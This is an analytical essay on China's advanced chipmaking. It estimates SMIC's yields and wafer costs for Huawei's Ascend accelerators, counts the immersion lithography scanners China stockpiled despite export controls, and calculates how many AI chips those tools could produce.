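A yield is hard to interpret without a die size, and most of these figures are reported without one. Under the Poisson model, a fab that gets 66 percent on a 140 mm² phone chip would get 14 percent on a 665 mm² accelerator at the same defect density. Wang gives a range across one phone chip and two accelerators, but his numbers come from a model that depends on "certain assumptions". The 910C figure is also uncertain because a teardown mentioned by Epoch AI found TSMC dies inside the 910C, so some of the chips used as evidence of SMIC's improving yield may have contained no SMIC logic.

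Rumoured production yields for SMIC's 5 nm process circulated before the process had reached production. In 2025, Wccftech reported one tipster's claim that it was yielding 60 to 70 percent and a rival tipster's view that the claim was invented. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear*, about the Kirin X90 laptop chip, cited an analyst's figure of 20 percent at 3,000 wafers a month. That chip turned out to use N+2.

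The wafer premium is just as uncertain. Asia Times relayed a *Financial Times* report that SMIC was charging 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm products, with a yield less than a third of TSMC's. A year later, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) passed on a report that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50 percent more to make, with a third of TSMC's yield. The second claim looks like a repetition of the first, with a price changed into a cost. The price of a working chip also depends on whether the premium applies to wafers or to working dies. If Huawei buys whole wafers, it pays for the dead dies, and the premium and the poor yield multiply to about 4.5 times TSMC's price per good die. If SMIC sells tested dies, its price already covers the dead ones, and multiplying would count them twice. Neither company has published the contract, which would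 show which case applies.

There is some evidence on how far yields can improve. Asia Times puts TSMC's 7 nm yield at 76 percent before it adopted EUV. It gives no die size, but the figure suggests that multipatterning alone need not hold a 7 nm process at 40 percent. Prospects for N+3 are less encouraging, because SMIC uses quadruple patterning for its finest wires, where TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning. Tom's Hardware warns that yield in the wiring layers can collapse abruptly once alignment errors use up the margin, while transistor defects degrade a chip more gradually.

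### Selling dies that are partly broken

An accelerator die consists largely of identical cores, so chip companies routinely switch off a damaged core and sell the die with the others working. The formulas so far leave this out and count any die with a flaw as unusable.

Take a die with 32 cores, the number that Tom's Hardware gives for the original Ascend 910, and assume that they cover 60 percent of its area. Assume also that Huawei sells any die with at least 30 working cores. A flaw in the other 40 percent, which holds shared parts such as memory controllers, still kills the die. For a 665 mm² die at a D0 of 0.3:

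- The chance that no flaw lands in the shared part is 45 percent.
- The chance that flaws hit no more than two cores is 89 percent.
- The yield is the product of the two, 40 percent, where the plain Poisson formula gives 14.

The same rule raises the yield of a 400 mm² die from 30 to 60 percent. A wafer then gives about 32 saleable large dies or 86 of the 400 mm² dies, with at most 6 percent of the cores disabled on any die sold. Salvage helps large dies most, so it weakens the case for shrinking them.

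Salvage may also explain two figures in the table of reported yields that otherwise conflict. If TD Cowen's 60 to 70 percent refers to phone chips of about 140 mm², the size Ahmad and Wagner measured for recent Kirins, then D0 was between 0.26 and 0.37 defects per cm². At that density only 9 to 18 percent of 665 mm² dies would be flawless, yet the *Financial Times* had reported a yield of nearly 40 percent for the 910C a few months earlier. A D0 of 0.3 with salvage gives 66 percent for the phone chip and 40 percent for the accelerator. Both reports could therefore be true if "yield" meant flawless chips in TD Cowen's figure and saleable chips in the *Financial Times*'s. The match depends on two convenient assumptions about the die, so it doesn't establish SMIC's defect density.

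### The silicon in a $20,000 accelerator

Epoch AI knows of no authoritative price for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, and assumes about $20,000. On the pessimistic figures (a $15,000 wafer, a defect density (D0) of 0.3 and no salvage), its two logic dies cost about $700, or 3.5 percent of the assumed price. Memory, packaging, testing, circuit boards, engineering and Huawei's profit make up the rest.

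The cost of the logic dies could rise a great deal before it made up a large share of the chip's selling price. For the two dies to account for half of a $20,000 price, they would have to cost $5,000 each, which means three good dies per wafer, a yield of about 2 percent. Doubling SMIC's wafer price to $30,000 would raise the dies' share of the selling price to only 7 percent.

The 43 good dies from one wafer make 21 accelerators, which would sell for about $420,000 in total. After paying for everything else in the package, Huawei could still bid far more than $15,000 for another wafer if SMIC had one to sell. Liang and Li (2026) describe the resulting queue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, and call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate limit on replacing Nvidia than Chinese firms' ability to design chips.

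Phone chips leave less room for extra manufacturing cost. A wafer holds about 450 dies of 140 mm². Each working die would cost about $170 at a yield of 20 percent and about $55 at 60 percent. A TSMC customer paying $10,000 per wafer and getting a 90 percent yield would pay about $25. The extra $30 to $145 per phone is hard to absorb on a mid-range model but manageable on a flagship.

The idea that Huawei makes some phone chips at a loss fits the bottom of that range. Commentators cited by Asia Times called SMIC's 5 nm work for Huawei more a political project than a commercial one, and the chip engineers it consulted thought 5 nm could cost several times as much without EUV as with it. But Huawei puts its Kirin chips in its own phones instead of selling them on the open market, so whether a loss falls on the chip or the phone depends on internal accounts, which Huawei doesn't publish. A phone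 that sells because it contains a Chinese chip can bring in enough to cover a high chip cost.

### Who pays the difference

One view is that the controls need only make advanced chips ruinously expensive to produce, not impossible. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president who helped develop immersion lithography, thought in 2023 that SMIC could make 5 nm chips with its existing machines, but at very high cost.

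If the *Financial Times* is right that the Ascend line first turned a profit in early 2025, Huawei and SMIC had been making the chips at a loss until then, with yields of around 20 percent a year earlier. There are three obvious candidates for who covered the losses.

Buyers carry part of the cost. Nvidia's B300 offers 13.5 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) of very low-precision arithmetic for roughly $40,000, while Huawei's Ascend 950DT offers 2 petaflops for an assumed $20,000. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on the Nvidia chip buys 3.4 times as much computing. The two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar, which limits some kinds of work more than arithmetic does, but Nvidia's more mature software probably widens the gap in practice. A Chinese cloud company that buys Ascends because it cannot freely buy Nvidia chips therefore gets less AI from the same budget. This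 is a real effect of the controls, even where no company records it as a loss.

The Chinese state pays another part of the cost. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) concluded that China's advanced logic fabs would not be viable without subsidies, but that the subsidies needed are tiny compared with those China has given to electric cars, steel and solar panels. They estimated that Huawei received $30 billion in state funding in 2023. A rough calculation supports their view that the subsidies needed are small. TD Cowen estimated SMIC's 7 nm capacity in mid-2025 at about 20,000 wafers a month. Covering a $5,000 premium on all of those wafers would cost $1.2 billion a year, and paying for the wafers outright would cost $3.6 billion a year.

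Some state support comes in forms other than cash. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to its Chinese competitor Hua Hong at the government's direction. A company acting on its own would be unlikely to share its most valuable process technology with a competitor during a shortage.

SMIC is the third candidate for who bears the cost, and its accounts are the only audited or regularly published numbers in this argument.

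### What SMIC's results can and cannot settle

SMIC (中芯国际, 2026) reported revenue of $3,006 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, with its factories 93.7 percent full. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 20.1 to 25.3 percent in one quarter, which it attributes to higher average prices and a different mix of products. In *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC had told customers to expect "fairer pricing" (James, 2026). The headline also claimed that US sanctions had handed SMIC a captive AI market.

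SMIC's results improved further in the third quarter, when revenue reached $3.19 billion, utilisation 97.3 percent and gross margin 29.9 percent, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC expects the margin to fall back to between 26 and 28 percent in the fourth quarter.

Direct subsidy plays a modest part in these figures. SMIC's "other operating income", which it says varies mainly with government funding, was $113 million in the second quarter. Operating profit was $534 million, so the company would have made an operating profit without any of that income. The figure for other operating income doesn't include the benefits of cheap loans, state shareholders and customers instructed to buy Chinese products, which may matter more.

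It would be a mistake, though, to read these profits as proof that 7 nm-class chips pay their way. SMIC breaks down its revenue by region, customer industry and wafer size, and does not publish margins by process. Much of the recent growth comes from the chips that sit around an AI processor, such as power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. 财新网's *中芯国际二季度净利润同比增217.5% 人工智能配套芯片收入环比增4成* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, reports that revenue from these companion chips rose by about 40 percent in the second quarter alone. SMIC's co-chief executive gave the same reason for beating its third-quarter forecast, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) says that such chips mostly use processes of 28 nm and older. (Both of these articles come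 from a state-run newspaper.)

凤凰网 calculates that SMIC's revenue was about $1,008 per 200 mm-equivalent wafer in the third quarter. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so the average one brought in about $2,270, less than a sixth of the $15,000 assumed here for a 7 nm-class wafer. Advanced wafers must therefore be a small share of volume, but they could be a much larger share of revenue. At $15,000 each, 20,000 wafers a month would fill only 4 percent of SMIC's capacity but bring in about $900 million every three months, more than a quarter of its wafer revenue. Only SMIC and its auditors know whether those wafers earn a profit or are subsidized by older ones.

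SMIC's accounts suggest that it would keep its advanced lines running even if they lost money. Depreciation, the yearly charge for machines already bought, made up 41 percent of its production costs in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third, and stopping production would save none of that. On average figures, SMIC could cut its prices until they covered just under 60 percent of its production costs and still take in enough cash to pay for materials, power and staff. Advanced lines use more expensive equipment than the average, so their share of sunk cost is probably higher. Once a Chinese fab has paid ASML for a scanner, it therefore loses less by running the machine at a poor yield than by leaving it in storage, as long as sales cover those cash costs.

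Cost could still limit expansion, because new fabs need new money. SMIC spent $1.84 billion on capital equipment and buildings in the second quarter and $1.09 billion in the third, when it also put $1.3 billion into associated companies it did not name. It ended September with $14.9 billion of debt against $13.4 billion in cash and deposits. With those finances, SMIC can keep building for some time, and a government that wants the chips can lend it more.

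At a D0 of 0.3 and without salvage, 86 percent of the large dies on a wafer are scrapped, which wastes the same share of the exposures used to print them. Huawei can cover the cost of the lost silicon from the price of the accelerators that work, but no payment to SMIC can recover the hours an NXT:1980i spent printing defective dies.

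## How many tools did China buy before the rules tightened?

By the start of 2026, Chinese chipmakers had received about 343 immersion scanners, according to the most detailed public count. About half arrived in 2024 and 2025. Less than a third arrived before the end of 2022, the year the United States imposed its first broad controls on chipmaking tools, although people often call the stockpile "pre-control inventory".

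China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV scanners, according to the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a policy group that wants to end all sales of immersion scanners to China. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reported the headline numbers in October 2026, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives a breakdown by model. It lists 270 NXT:1980i, 22 NXT:2050i and 6 NXT:2000i machines. (These add up to 298, although WinFuture puts their total at 296.) The remaining 45 are presumably older ASML models, a few NXT:2100i, or scanners from ASML's Japanese rival Nikon.

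WinFuture does not explain how the centre reached these figures, and warns that ASML's published data can't confirm them. ASML reports how many immersion scanners it sells worldwide and how much of its revenue comes from China, but not how many of those scanners go there.

### Checking the count

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, uses sales records that the committee requested from the five largest toolmakers. All five cooperated: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The committee did not verify the companies' data, but these records are still the best evidence available on who bought what.

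The committee used ASML's records to calculate China's share of the company's immersion scanner sales in each year from 2022 to 2024. Multiplying those shares by the worldwide sales in ASML's annual reports gives the number of machines sold to China. The table's share for 2025 comes from dividing the centre's estimate of that number by the worldwide figure in HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

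| Year | ASML immersion scanners sold worldwide | China's share | Scanners sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 |
| 2025 | 131 | 68% (implied) | 89 (centre's estimate) |

The result for 2024 exactly matches the centre's figure for that year, but this is weak confirmation because the centre may have done the same multiplication. The centre counts machines held by Chinese chipmakers, while the committee's data cover sales to China, which may include sales to foreign-owned plants there. If any of the 90 machines went to such a plant, the centre's figure is slightly too high.

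The committee's order figures are consistent with the centre's breakdown by model if Chinese fabs bought most of their NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i scanners in 2023, just before the sales stopped. The committee found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. If Chinese firms bought 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024, they bought a little over 30 in 2023, which leaves about 25 of that year's 56 scanners for other models. The centre counts 28 NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i scanners in total.

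The prices are plausible too. The centre estimates that Chinese firms spent more than €11.6 billion on the 179 NXT:1980i they bought in 2024 and 2025, or about €65 million each. ASML's worldwide system sales in 2024 were €21.8 billion, of which 41 percent, about €8.9 billion, came from China. (WinFuture describes the 41 percent as a share of machines delivered, but the committee puts China's share of lithography machines at 59 percent, so 41 percent must be its share by value.) Ninety immersion scanners at €65 million each would account for €5.8 billion, leaving about €3 billion for other equipment and roughly 157 dry scanners, which are much cheaper.

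The 2025 estimate is the least certain of the recent ones because the committee's data stop in the spring of that year. ASML's sales give it some support. China accounted for 33 percent of the company's system sales in 2025, more than the "a bit over 25%" its chief executive had expected.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field, refers to a higher estimate of 350 scanners worth over $25 billion. That is about $71 million each, close to the centre's average of €65 million (about $74 million). The agreement adds little confidence if both estimates use the same data.

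The count of 167 machines sold between 2022 and 2024 is fairly solid. The counts for 2025 (89) and for machines that must have arrived before 2022 (about 87) are less certain. If both were off by a quarter in the same direction, the total would still be between about 300 and 390.

### Bought after the controls, and often with permission

About 108 of the 343 scanners reached China by the end of 2022, and about 235 arrived over the next three years. Whether a scanner counts as "pre-control" therefore depends on which control is used as the cutoff. More than two-thirds arrived after the October 2022 rule. Excluding deliveries in 2025 and the last months of 2024, nearly all arrived before the NXT:1980i needed a Dutch licence for every buyer in China.

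China was still adding to its stockpile in 2025, months after the Netherlands began requiring a licence to export the NXT:1980i. If the centre's estimate is right, Dutch officials approved the export of about 89 of these machines that year, almost as many as ASML had sold to China the year before. One licence can cover several machines, so officials may have granted far fewer than 89 licences.

American officials also approved sales to companies they had already restricted. The committee obtained records of 262 licence applications that two unnamed toolmakers made between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC or its affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 149 of them and refused 27. The others were still pending or had gone back to the applicant without a decision. The records do not identify the items. The committee thinks the approved ones were very likely not advanced equipment, though plenty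 of ordinary equipment is useful on an advanced production line.

Fear of tighter rules was probably not the only reason for the rush. Some toolmakers told the committee that they shipped Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022 to make up for spending cuts by customers elsewhere in 2023. Some scanners that arrived after the October 2022 rule could therefore have been ordered before it. But a backlog does not easily explain why orders for one model nearly tripled in 2024, just as newer models in the same family became unavailable.

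China's purchases seem to have slowed since. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that China accounted for roughly 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026. That figure includes servicing, so it isn't directly comparable with China's 33 percent share of system sales in 2025, and because ASML is growing, a smaller share can still mean many machines. The centre's count ends at the start of 2026, so the fleet is probably somewhat larger now.

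### Who has them

Nobody has published a list of scanners by factory. The closest substitute is the committee's comparison of the toolmakers' 30 biggest customers in China from 2022 to 2024. Five companies that the United States has since restricted, or had restricted already, appear on all five toolmakers' lists:

- SMIC's Beijing company
- YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory
- SwaySure, PST and SiEn, three chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei

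"Restricted" here means that a company appears on at least one of three US government lists or is a known affiliate of a listed company. The lists are the Commerce Department's Entity List, the Treasury's list of companies in which Americans may not invest, and the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies.

Four of the five toolmakers also had other SMIC companies among their top customers. CXMT, China's main producer of DRAM (the working memory in computers), was a top customer of four, and a sister company that the United States has not restricted was a top customer of all five. PXW, a Huawei-linked maker of advanced logic chips, was a top customer only of ASML and Tokyo Electron. One investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen owns PXW, SwaySure and PST, as well as SiCarrier, a toolmaker that hopes to replace ASML in China.

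These lists cover every kind of equipment, so a company's place on one does not prove that it has many immersion scanners, but they do show that the fleet is spread well beyond SMIC. YMTC and CXMT use their scanners to print memory, and most of those scanners will probably continue to do so, which leaves fewer than 343 machines for making AI logic dies. CXMT's scanners may still contribute to AI hardware, because the company plans to make HBM. Hua Hong would also need immersion scanners to run the 7 nm-class processes that SMIC is licensing to it.

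The sales data also give a rough idea of how many machines went to buyers that Washington had not yet listed. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of goods and services to Chinese companies that were already under restriction. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, and the three American firms together sold them $786 million. At about $74 million per machine, those companies could have bought at most 40 immersion scanners from ASML, so at least 50 of the 90 sold that year went to companies on none of the three lists. Washington added some of those companies, including SwaySure, PST and SiEn, to the Entity List in December 2024.

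A scanner may be working somewhere else in a few years. Companies ultimately majority-owned by the Chinese state provided 69 percent of the five toolmakers' revenue from China in 2024. The government can tell SMIC to share its best process with a competitor, so it can probably also have scanners transferred between companies, whatever the export licences require.

### How many are running

@lithos_graphein describes the 350 scanners as "in operation", but WinFuture says it is unclear how many of the NXT:1980i and newer models are still in use. WinFuture's caution seems right, because the centre counted deliveries, and a delivered scanner may be printing wafers, waiting for a factory, or being used for spare parts. The oldest scanners in the count could be 14 years old.

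There is some evidence that SMIC had more scanners than it needed even before the buying rush of 2024 and 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, in a passage reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, cites industry sources who said in December 2024 that SMIC had enough ASML immersion scanners to process 85,000 wafers a month on its 14 nm and finer processes. SMIC had reportedly acquired those machines before the Dutch controls of 2023. TD Cowen estimated SMIC's 7 nm capacity in mid-2025 at only about 20,000 wafers a month. The 14 nm line accounts for some of the difference, and SMIC may use some of the scanners for older products, but those uses seem unlikely to account for all 65,000 wafers.

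SMIC's accounts show that its factories are almost full, so the lines it has already fitted out can't have much idle capacity. Any large reserve must consist mostly of scanners that SMIC has not yet put into production, which its utilisation rate doesn't count. Gerke, in *China hortet ASML-Technik*, reports that the hoarded machines should be enough for several years of expansion, which would make little sense if nearly all of them were already running.

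This evidence doesn't include a count of the machines in use. A fair guess is that most are, many of them making 28 nm chips and memory, and that a substantial minority, mainly those delivered since 2024, are in storage or in half-finished fabs. New factories normally take time to start production after their tools arrive, so an uninstalled scanner isn't necessarily evidence of hoarding.

### Etchers, deposition tools and inspection machines

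Multipatterning takes many etching and deposition machines, and Chinese buyers stocked up on those too. The five toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of their worldwide revenue.

The committee's figures allow a rough split of that sum by company, though the committee does not divide it by type of tool. ASML received a little over $11 billion. Lam, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines, received about $6.3 billion. Tokyo Electron, which makes those machines and the ones that coat wafers with resist, received about $5.8 billion. That leaves some $15 billion for Applied Materials, which sells most kinds of chipmaking equipment except scanners, and KLA, which specialises in inspection and measurement. Together, these four companies received more than twice as much as ASML.

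These sums include servicing and spare parts, and much of the equipment went to plants making 28 nm and older chips. The companies' financial years also don't line up exactly. The figures don't show how many etchers are available for a new 7 nm-class line, and no public count comparable to the centre's exists for tools other than scanners.

Lam's sales show how quickly buying could shift from one customer to another. Between 2023 and 2024, its revenue from Chinese companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its revenue from all the companies that were under restriction by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that newer companies, some of them linked to Huawei, were buying what the restricted ones no longer could. The new customers may also have been equipping their own factories, and the committee does not accuse Lam of breaking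 any law.

SMIC's advanced fabs had fewer options, because under the rules they lost access to American tools about a year before they lost access to ASML's less advanced scanners. That gap may be why, according to CSIS, scanners were not the bottleneck when SMIC tried to expand its 7 nm production.

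## How many AI chips could the stockpiled tools make?

Chinese chipmakers own far more immersion scanners than they need for the 7 nm-class wafers they make today. Under mid-range assumptions, about 33 scanners could print 80,000 such wafers a month, the output that *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) forecasts for SMIC in 2027. The installed fleet has about 343 scanners. Some are used for other products, but the gap is so wide that the number of scanners is a poor guide to how many AI chips China will make.

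### From machine hours to wafers

A pass is one trip of one wafer through a scanner. Two lines of arithmetic turn passes into wafers:

passes per month = wafers per hour × hours in a month × share of the time in real use

wafer starts per month = passes per month ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

ASML's paper *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes how design changes raised the scanner's speed from 250 to 275 wafers an hour, because multipatterning had increased the number of exposures that customers needed. ASML's current flagship immersion scanners reach 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. For a fleet that mixes older and newer machines, 275 is the safer figure.

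A month has about 730 hours, so a scanner that never stopped would make about 200,000 passes a month, or 2.4 million a year. Fedasiuk and Torres, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, give the same annual figure as a theoretical maximum.

No scanner gets near that ceiling. Scanners stop for maintenance and repairs, wait for wafers from other tools, print test wafers, and sometimes reprint badly aligned layers. ASML also measures the rated speed under standard test conditions, which real products don't always match. Chinese fabs don't publish how much of the ceiling they reach. The 60 percent used here, or about 120,000 passes a month, is an assumption, and a well-run commercial fab would probably exceed it.

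### How many exposures does a wafer need?

The number of immersion exposures per wafer is harder to estimate. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives up to 34 patterning steps for a 7 nm chip made with DUV, against nine with EUV. These numbers are much older than the article. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, gave the same pair in a press report quoted in *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*, a forum thread from about 2014. He was forecasting a process that nobody had yet put into production, and he had a reason to make immersion look laborious because ASML sold EUV scanners. *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* (eeNews Europe) quotes an even more pessimistic forecast from him, that some 7 nm layers would need as many as 13 immersion passes without EUV.

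At the other end, Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm-class chip. This count includes coarse layers that a fab can print on cheaper dry scanners, so it overstates the work for immersion machines. But it may leave out some of the repeated steps, because Fedasiuk and Torres add that a fab without EUV must double- or quadruple-pattern the dozen or so most critical layers.

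The layers of SMIC's N+3 process allow a rough check:

- The fins and the lowest metal layer need quadruple patterning, at up to five masks each, which makes 10.
- The gates and the next three metal layers need double patterning. At three masks each, counting the cuts, that makes 12.
- The three metal layers above those need one exposure each, which makes 3.
- Contacts and vias, the vertical plugs that join one layer to the next, add perhaps six more layers at two or three masks each, which makes 12 to 18.

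The total is 37 to 43 steps, not counting any other layers near the transistors that are too fine for a dry scanner. That is already more than the 34 steps van den Brink forecast.

Fifty exposures per wafer is therefore a reasonable working figure. At 60 percent utilization, one scanner then supports about 2,400 wafer starts a month, so 80,000 starts a month need about 33 scanners. The table gives the number of scanners needed for that output under other assumptions.

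| Immersion exposures per wafer | 40% real use | 60% real use | 80% real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 34 | 23 | 17 |
| 50 | 50 | 33 | 25 |
| 80 | 80 | 53 | 40 |

Even the worst case in the table, 80 scanners, is less than a quarter of the fleet. A fab running newer machines at 330 wafers an hour would need one-sixth fewer scanners in every case.

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so scanners China bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts, presumably per year. They don't state how many exposures per wafer they assumed. Ninety scanners running nonstop at their theoretical maximum would make 217 million passes a year, enough for three to five million wafers at 43 to 72 exposures each. That exposure count is reasonable, but real scanners don't run nonstop. At 60 percent utilization and 50 exposures per wafer, they would support 2.6 million starts a year,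 so the estimate is somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude.

### From wafers to accelerators

Two more numbers turn wafers into AI chips:

accelerators = wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ logic dies per accelerator

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and its Ascend 950 uses two of about 400 mm². The table is based on 20,000 wafer starts a month, which about eight scanners could print, with every wafer going to one kind of accelerator for a year. The yields are calculated from a defect density of 0.3 per square centimetre, except in the 20 percent case.

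| Accelerator | Which dies Huawei can sell | Good dies per wafer | Accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Flawless only | 11 | 1.3 million |
| 910C | Also dies with one or two dead cores | 32 | 3.8 million |
| 950 | 20 percent of all dies | 29 | 3.5 million |
| 950 | Flawless only | 43 | 5.2 million |
| 950 | Also dies with one or two dead cores | 86 | 10.3 million |

Estimates for the same wafers and eight scanners range from 1.3 to 10.3 million chips. They differ only in their assumptions about yield, die size and Huawei's willingness to sell damaged dies. All of them assume no losses in packaging and enough HBM for Huawei, which is a separate constraint.

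The formula can also be used to check some published claims. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". That can't be right for dies of the 910C's size, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million of them, before any defects. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* restates the claim as several million chips a year, which the table supports. Patel and colleagues also claim that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year by devoting all its advanced lines to them. That would require yields near the better of the table's two 910C rows. At 60,000 wafer starts a month, 32 good dies per wafer gives 23 million a year and 11 gives 8 million.

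Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports an estimate that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield would make 400,000 910Cs a month. The arithmetic works if each wafer holds 80 dies, 16 of them good, and each 910C uses two dies.

Huawei's actual plans are small by comparison. It reportedly wants to make 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). Those need 1.5 million logic dies, or about 2,900 wafers a month at 43 good dies per wafer, which is slightly more than one scanner can process. If the yield on N+3 were only 5 percent, they would need about 18,000 wafers a month and seven or eight scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a Huawei target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026 and judge that the fleet will almost certainly be capable of it, which is a very safe judgment as far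 as scanner capacity is concerned.

Past shipments don't test the calculation, because Huawei had enough TSMC dies to make every Ascend chip it shipped in 2024 and 2025, though SMIC did supply some wafers. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascends, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest were single-die 910Bs, the total used about 1.5 million logic dies. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC, in what Patel and colleagues describe as a violation of export controls. They expected the TSMC dies to run out by the middle of 2026, so the 950PR is the first large test of what Chinese fabs can do by themselves.

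### What analysts expect SMIC to make

Forecasts of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by a factor of two or more, partly because SMIC doesn't publish the figure. The last column shows how many scanners each forecast would require, assuming 50 exposures per wafer and 60 percent actual utilization.

| Date | Wafer starts per month | What the figure describes | Reported by | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
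| Mid-2025 | 20,000 | TD Cowen's estimate of SMIC's 7 nm capacity | LaPedus | 8 |
| End of 2025 | 45,000 | Forecast for SMIC at 7 nm and below | Patel and colleagues | 19 |
| End of 2025 | 50,000 | Reported SMIC target for 7 nm | Wccftech | 21 |
| 2026 | 60,000 | Forecast for SMIC at 7 nm and below | Patel and colleagues | 25 |
| 2027 | 80,000 | Forecast for SMIC at 7 nm and below | Patel and colleagues | 33 |
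| After a two-year expansion | 100,000 | Reported goal for 7 nm and 5 nm | Tom's Hardware | 42 |
| 2030 | 500,000 | Reported goal for 7 nm and 5 nm | Tom's Hardware | 208 |

Other evidence suggests that Patel and colleagues' numbers are on the high side, although they call them conservative. For the numbers to be right, SMIC's capacity would have had to more than double from TD Cowen's mid-2025 figure in about six months. Tom's Hardware puts all of SMIC's capacity at 22 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, and at 50,000 to 60,000 or higher in 2026. If that is right, SMIC could have had 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm only by using almost none of that capacity for older processes such as 14 nm. The goal of 100,000 is also supposed to be a five-fold increase, which implies a starting point of 20,000, the same as TD Cowen's figure. SMIC's advanced capacity in late 2026 is probably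 between 30,000 and 60,000 wafer starts a month.

These totals leave out Huawei's own plants. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs of unclear ownership, which could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. A larger total would still require few extra scanners relative to China's purchases. In TechInsights' scenario for a full Chinese push into data-centre chips, foundries such as SMIC double their wafer production. Going from 60,000 to 120,000 advanced wafers a month would occupy about 25 more scanners, and China bought about 90 in 2024 alone.

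AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study of how soon China could build its own scanners, argues that until China has good enough domestic immersion machines, it can expand 7 nm production only through imports that the Dutch government controls. That seems too strong for the next few years. If China's existing machines keep running and their owners are willing to use them for logic, they could comfortably support every figure in the table up to 100,000 wafers a month, but not the 2030 goal.

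### Why the factories fall so far short of the scanners

Scanners are normally the most expensive machines in a fab, so owners buy enough other equipment to keep them busy. In most fabs, lithography therefore limits the quantity of chips as well as their quality. @lithos_graphein describes it as the technology that "sets the ceiling on what a fab can make". Export controls reversed this in China, where chipmakers could buy scanners more easily than some of the tools used alongside them, so those tools became the limit.

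SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, describes a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month as having more than 5,000 pieces of equipment. For 7 nm-class work, such a fab would need about 42 immersion scanners, less than 1 percent of its machines. Multipatterning makes the other tools even more important because it requires extra etching and deposition. AI Futures Project says that controls already cover advanced tools for deposition, etching and metrology (measuring what the other machines have done), and that a shortage of these tools could limit advanced production.

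Wccftech reports that SMIC got around the shortage by buying machines from two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, in a deal negotiated in late 2024 and completed in early 2025. The sellers had told American toolmakers that they would use the equipment only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. SMIC's reported target of 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm depended on those machines. If the account is accurate, SMIC accepted some trouble and legal risk to get etchers and similar tools at a time when it seems to have had spare scanners.

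Getting buildings and people ready also takes time. A scanner needs a clean room with steady temperature and very little vibration, and a new line spends months on test wafers before it makes anything to sell. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's network is building large new clean rooms, and they forecast that SMIC will add capacity for 15,000 to 20,000 advanced wafers a month each year. That would require six to eight more scanners a year.

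Experience may be the scarcest of these inputs. AI Futures Project observes that SMIC and its Chinese peers are younger and smaller than TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and that their engineers may be less able to tell whether a flaw on a wafer came from the scanner or from another step. In a process with 50 immersion exposures, a flaw has many possible sources. The American specialists who would normally help with such problems have left the advanced Chinese fabs.

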